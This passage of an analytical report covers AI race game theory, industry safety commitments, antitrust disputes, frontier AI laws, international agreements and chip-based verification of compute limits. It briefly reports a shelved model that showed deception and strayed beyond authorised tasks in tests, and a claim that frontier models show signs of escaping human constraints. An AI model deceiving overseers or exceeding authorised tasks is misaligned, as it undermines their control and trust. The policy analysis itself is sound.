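- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added a risk of *ε*. So it loses *ε*/*n*.

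The teams stop cutting corners at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), where the gain equals the loss. Adding rivals doesn't change the gain but reduces the loss, because a team that is unlikely to win has less to fear from its own carelessness.

With three teams, full enmity and *µ* set to 1, every team chooses a safety of one third. Each has a one in three chance of winning and then a one in three chance of success, so its expected payoff is 0.11. If all three agreed on full safety, each could expect 0.33 and nobody would cause a disaster. But a team that secretly lowered its safety to 0.7 while the others kept their word would win 62% of the time, which would raise its expected payoff to 0.44 and create a 19% risk of disaster. Cheating is less tempting with two teams, but the best available cheat still raises a team's payoff from 0.50 to 0.54.

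### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams have more information. If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the greatest risks. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader chooses a safety of *Δ*/*e*, again up to 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. This is just enough safety that the second team has no reason to cut corners to overtake it.

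The table gives the risk of disaster when *µ* is 1 and enmity is one half.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing. Two such teams take no risks, but they run a 42% risk of disaster once they can see how close the race is. Real companies are closer to the second case, since anyone can look up their scores on public tests, and in 2026 the top two were often one point apart.

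Adding teams nearly always increases the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is large. With enmity at one half and *µ* at 5, the risk is then 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

The model leaves out most of what would make an agreement possible. Each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it can't punish a rival that cheats. All the teams feel the same enmity towards one another, and the first AI determines the outcome. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that agreements could move the teams away from a dangerous equilibrium, but the model doesn't include a way for teams to make them.

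### When companies can respond to each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two companies that can each change speed at any time, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. Whenever the leading company's capability is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. A company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

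If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and they can sustain a slower pace. At intermediate levels of risk, the same two companies may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.

The risk from racing may have to be very high before slowing down is more profitable. Suppose profits grow 20% a year when both companies race, and 10% a year when both advance only as fast as safety research. If the risk from racing is constant, racing has the higher expected value unless that risk is above about 10% a year. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. A 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year, so two companies that cared only about profit would keep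 racing in this example even if they accepted an estimate of 10%. Companies that also counted the harm to everyone else would slow down at a lower level of risk.

The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar pattern. Two players who always develop safely can each expect a payoff of 59. A player who always develops unsafely against a safe rival gets 121.6, unless a disaster wipes out that payoff. If players can't react to each other, both developing safely is an equilibrium only when an unsafe player's chance of disaster is at least 51.5%. Both developing unsafely is an equilibrium as long as that chance is no higher than 92.1%.

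Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of seeing a rival's progress. When a company can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it gains more from cheating. The conclusions differ because companies that choose their level of safety only once can respond to a close rival only by taking more risks, while companies that can keep adjusting it can catch the rival cheating and respond. The second case is closer to the AI industry, where development continues for years, although public rankings show only the models that companies have released.

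### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased weights. The promises applied to models more powerful than any then available, and did not limit how fast a company could develop them. Meta, which had published the weights of Llama 2 three days earlier, could sign and keep publishing weights because the promise to protect weights covered only those a company chose to keep private. Agreement among all seven is weak evidence for the coordination claim, since signing required so little of them.

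The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more demanding. Each company agreed to define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Among Chinese companies, Zhipu (Z.ai) signed, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not.

Every company set its own limits, and nobody could penalise a company for relaxing them later. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its limits, so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause protects a careful company from losing to a less careful rival, but if every company had one, a single careless release could lead them all to relax their limits.

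### The call to slow down in September 2026

The next attempt concerned the pace of AI development. On 12 September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention work could keep up. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details still needed work.

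The leaders agreed in public that they were moving too fast, but their promises were much narrower. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei only hoped that the companies would later set limits on the rate of progress.

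Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that these evaluators will be weaker than the bank supervisors Amodei took as a model. The bank doesn't pay its supervisor, who can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator inside an AI company can look, warn and perhaps publish, but can't stop a training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give the evaluators independent funding and the authority to halt a short, published list of actions.

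They also doubt that investors will let the companies slow down. They cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments of that size needs its revenue to keep growing, whatever its chief executive believes about the risks.

Anthropic slowed down somewhat on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei disclosed a delay in training in a second essay, published at the end of November. The essay also proposed principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five, including embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without people.

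### The antitrust dispute

Six days after the first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). The plaintiffs rely mainly on the public statements of 12 September, but also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

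The plaintiffs may struggle to show that there was an agreement, since four executives can support the same idea in public without having made a deal. But any real deal would face their objection to companies slowing down together, which is the only way the companies think a slowdown would work. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own.

Three or four companies can negotiate more easily than fifty, but an agreement among the companies that dominate a market looks much more like a cartel. Fudenberg and Koh note that some critics already suspected that government intervention would mainly protect the existing companies and their profits.

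Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published experts' answers in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance might be enough to let companies share test results or design common evaluations, which customers have little reason to mind. But a slowdown needs a joint limit on how good next year's products may be, which is much harder to defend.

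### OpenAI's shelved release

A company can still hold back without anyone else's agreement. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

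OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models, with two from Google and one from Anthropic between 28 October and 18 November. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and was second in Artificial Analysis' ranking by the 18th.

Withholding a single model therefore did OpenAI little harm, at least in the rankings. This is encouraging for anyone who wants companies to withhold models that fail their own tests. It is weaker evidence that a company would slow its research, because OpenAI was selling a better model within two months. The episode also put no pressure on the other companies to hold anything back.

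### Laws for a few large developers

A government can set one rule for all the companies, which they can't safely do by themselves. With a government rule, there is no agreement between rivals for anyone to sue over, and the subscribers expressly accept this kind of regulation in their lawsuit.

Three American states have passed laws for frontier AI developers (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026; Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

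| Law | Starts | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

The New York law covers only a few companies because it applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This spares small firms, but selecting companies by size fits the frontier claim better than the training claim. A laboratory with $50 million in revenue could train a system above the danger threshold without having to file any of these reports with the state. The penalties are also light, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the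 smallest company the law covers.

These laws mainly require developers to disclose what they are doing. Congress is considering stronger proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could test models and block dangerous ones, and each would leave stronger state laws in place.

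- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

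The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the slowdown that the companies endorsed, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in mid-2028. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP will roughly double during 2027 alone. A regulator who planned for today's three leaders might therefore have to oversee many more companies.

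President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", according to Huamani. The United States has the legal power to control its leading companies, which are few enough for one regulator to visit, but in 2026 there wasn't enough political support for using that power.

### Companies in different countries

An American slowdown, whether voluntary or compulsory, would not bind Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the general problem that each company or country can slow itself but not the others. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and even a signatory might withdraw or move its work abroad if the contract required it to stop something valuable.

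How much this matters depends on the size of the slowdown. American companies led Chinese companies by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025. If the Americans halved their speed and the Chinese kept theirs, that lead would last 14 months. If the Americans slowed by a tenth, it would last almost six years. It would probably last somewhat longer in practice, because Chinese companies learn partly from American models and would have less to copy. Open-weight releases would shorten it, since one capable model from outside the agreement would be available everywhere.

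Companies have shown little ability to solve this among themselves. Developers from the United States and China signed the Seoul commitments, but each judges its own conduct. A binding agreement on speed between, say, Anthropic and Moonshot would need at least the tacit approval of two governments that see AI as a contest between them. Amodei himself thought the need to stay ahead of China limited how far democracies could slow down.

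His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), refers to "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". If that describes the present, an agreement among four American companies leaves out many of the people who could cause the harm.

Export controls give governments one way to restrain foreign companies without their consent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China as the most developed hardware control in operation. Ansari cites a model in which very tight export controls speed up the rival country's own chip industry, while loose ones are easy to evade. The American restrictions help keep Chinese companies behind the leaders, but don't commit those companies to a limit.

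### Agreements between states

States could impose limits that companies can't, and only two states are essential to a slowdown at the frontier. ABC News describes several levels of agreement that Amodei proposed between democracies and authoritarian governments. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest. He argued that each side would lose little strategic advantage by slowing down from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared this to treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent.

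In November 2026 two governments sounded more willing to discuss such things. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a British AI law. Like the American state laws, the proposed compact relies on openness and outside checks. Britain controls neither the leading companies nor the main supply of chips.

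China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). In the same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

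These statements make an agreement easier to imagine, but there was still none, even though only two parties were indispensable. China did not offer to limit its own companies in return for American limits, and the American president opposed limits of any kind.

The race itself may be part of the reason. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate even on safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when progress is hidden, so secrecy could make the race worse.

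Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that rivals have overcome this before. A treaty signed in 1987 allowed American and Soviet inspectors to visit each other's missile bases. Those inspectors could see and count missiles, but inspectors checking a limit on AI training would need to know what the chips in a data centre had been computing.

### Checking an agreement through chips

Plans that depend on the supply of chips often assume that the chips themselves could help coordinate or control the few projects. Ansari's April 2026 review sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to working. The mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least developed.

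| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, electricity monitoring, inspections in person, export controls |
| Possible after some engineering | A registry of chips, software that checks where a chip is |
| Still needs research | Chips that count their own operations, proof of how a model was trained, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments have signed cryptographically |

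Location checks are fairly cheap. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a system with several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

Finding out what a chip is doing is much harder. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. The H100 also has a protected area that can prove to an outsider which program is running. That protection does not yet extend across several chips working together, and the largest training runs use many thousands.

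Chips with reliable meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely enough. Counting from the date of the review, they would be in place between late 2031 and early 2034. By then other countries may be making advanced chips, and governments can require a meter in every chip only while production stays concentrated in a few friendly countries. As of 2023, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced kind. Ansari gives no date for when this concentration will end but thinks it will last about as long as it takes to develop and spread the meters.

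Better training methods may make control harder sooner. Companies have already trained models with 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. In one case the machines exchanged results only every 38 minutes. A developer could also divide a run between cloud companies, in theory presenting 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP, each small enough to escape notice. Models of this size are still far from the frontier, so these methods weaken a low, fixed limit on training more than a limit on the largest runs.

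A treaty could begin before metered chips are available. Inspectors could start with electricity records and visits to known data centres, as the MIRI proposal envisages, and accept that they would miss some cheating. The chips would not have to be tamper-proof either. Ansari thinks a state could break into a few chips but could not alter thousands one at a time, and that it would be enough if tampering left evidence for inspectors to find.

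The political objections are harder to solve through engineering. Whoever can switch off chips remotely has power over every country that imports them, and at present that power would mostly belong to the United States. One proposal is for chips to run only with a licence from a group of governments. If all of them had to approve the licence, any one government could shut down everyone's chips, and if a majority were enough, a country could be outvoted and lose the use of its chips.
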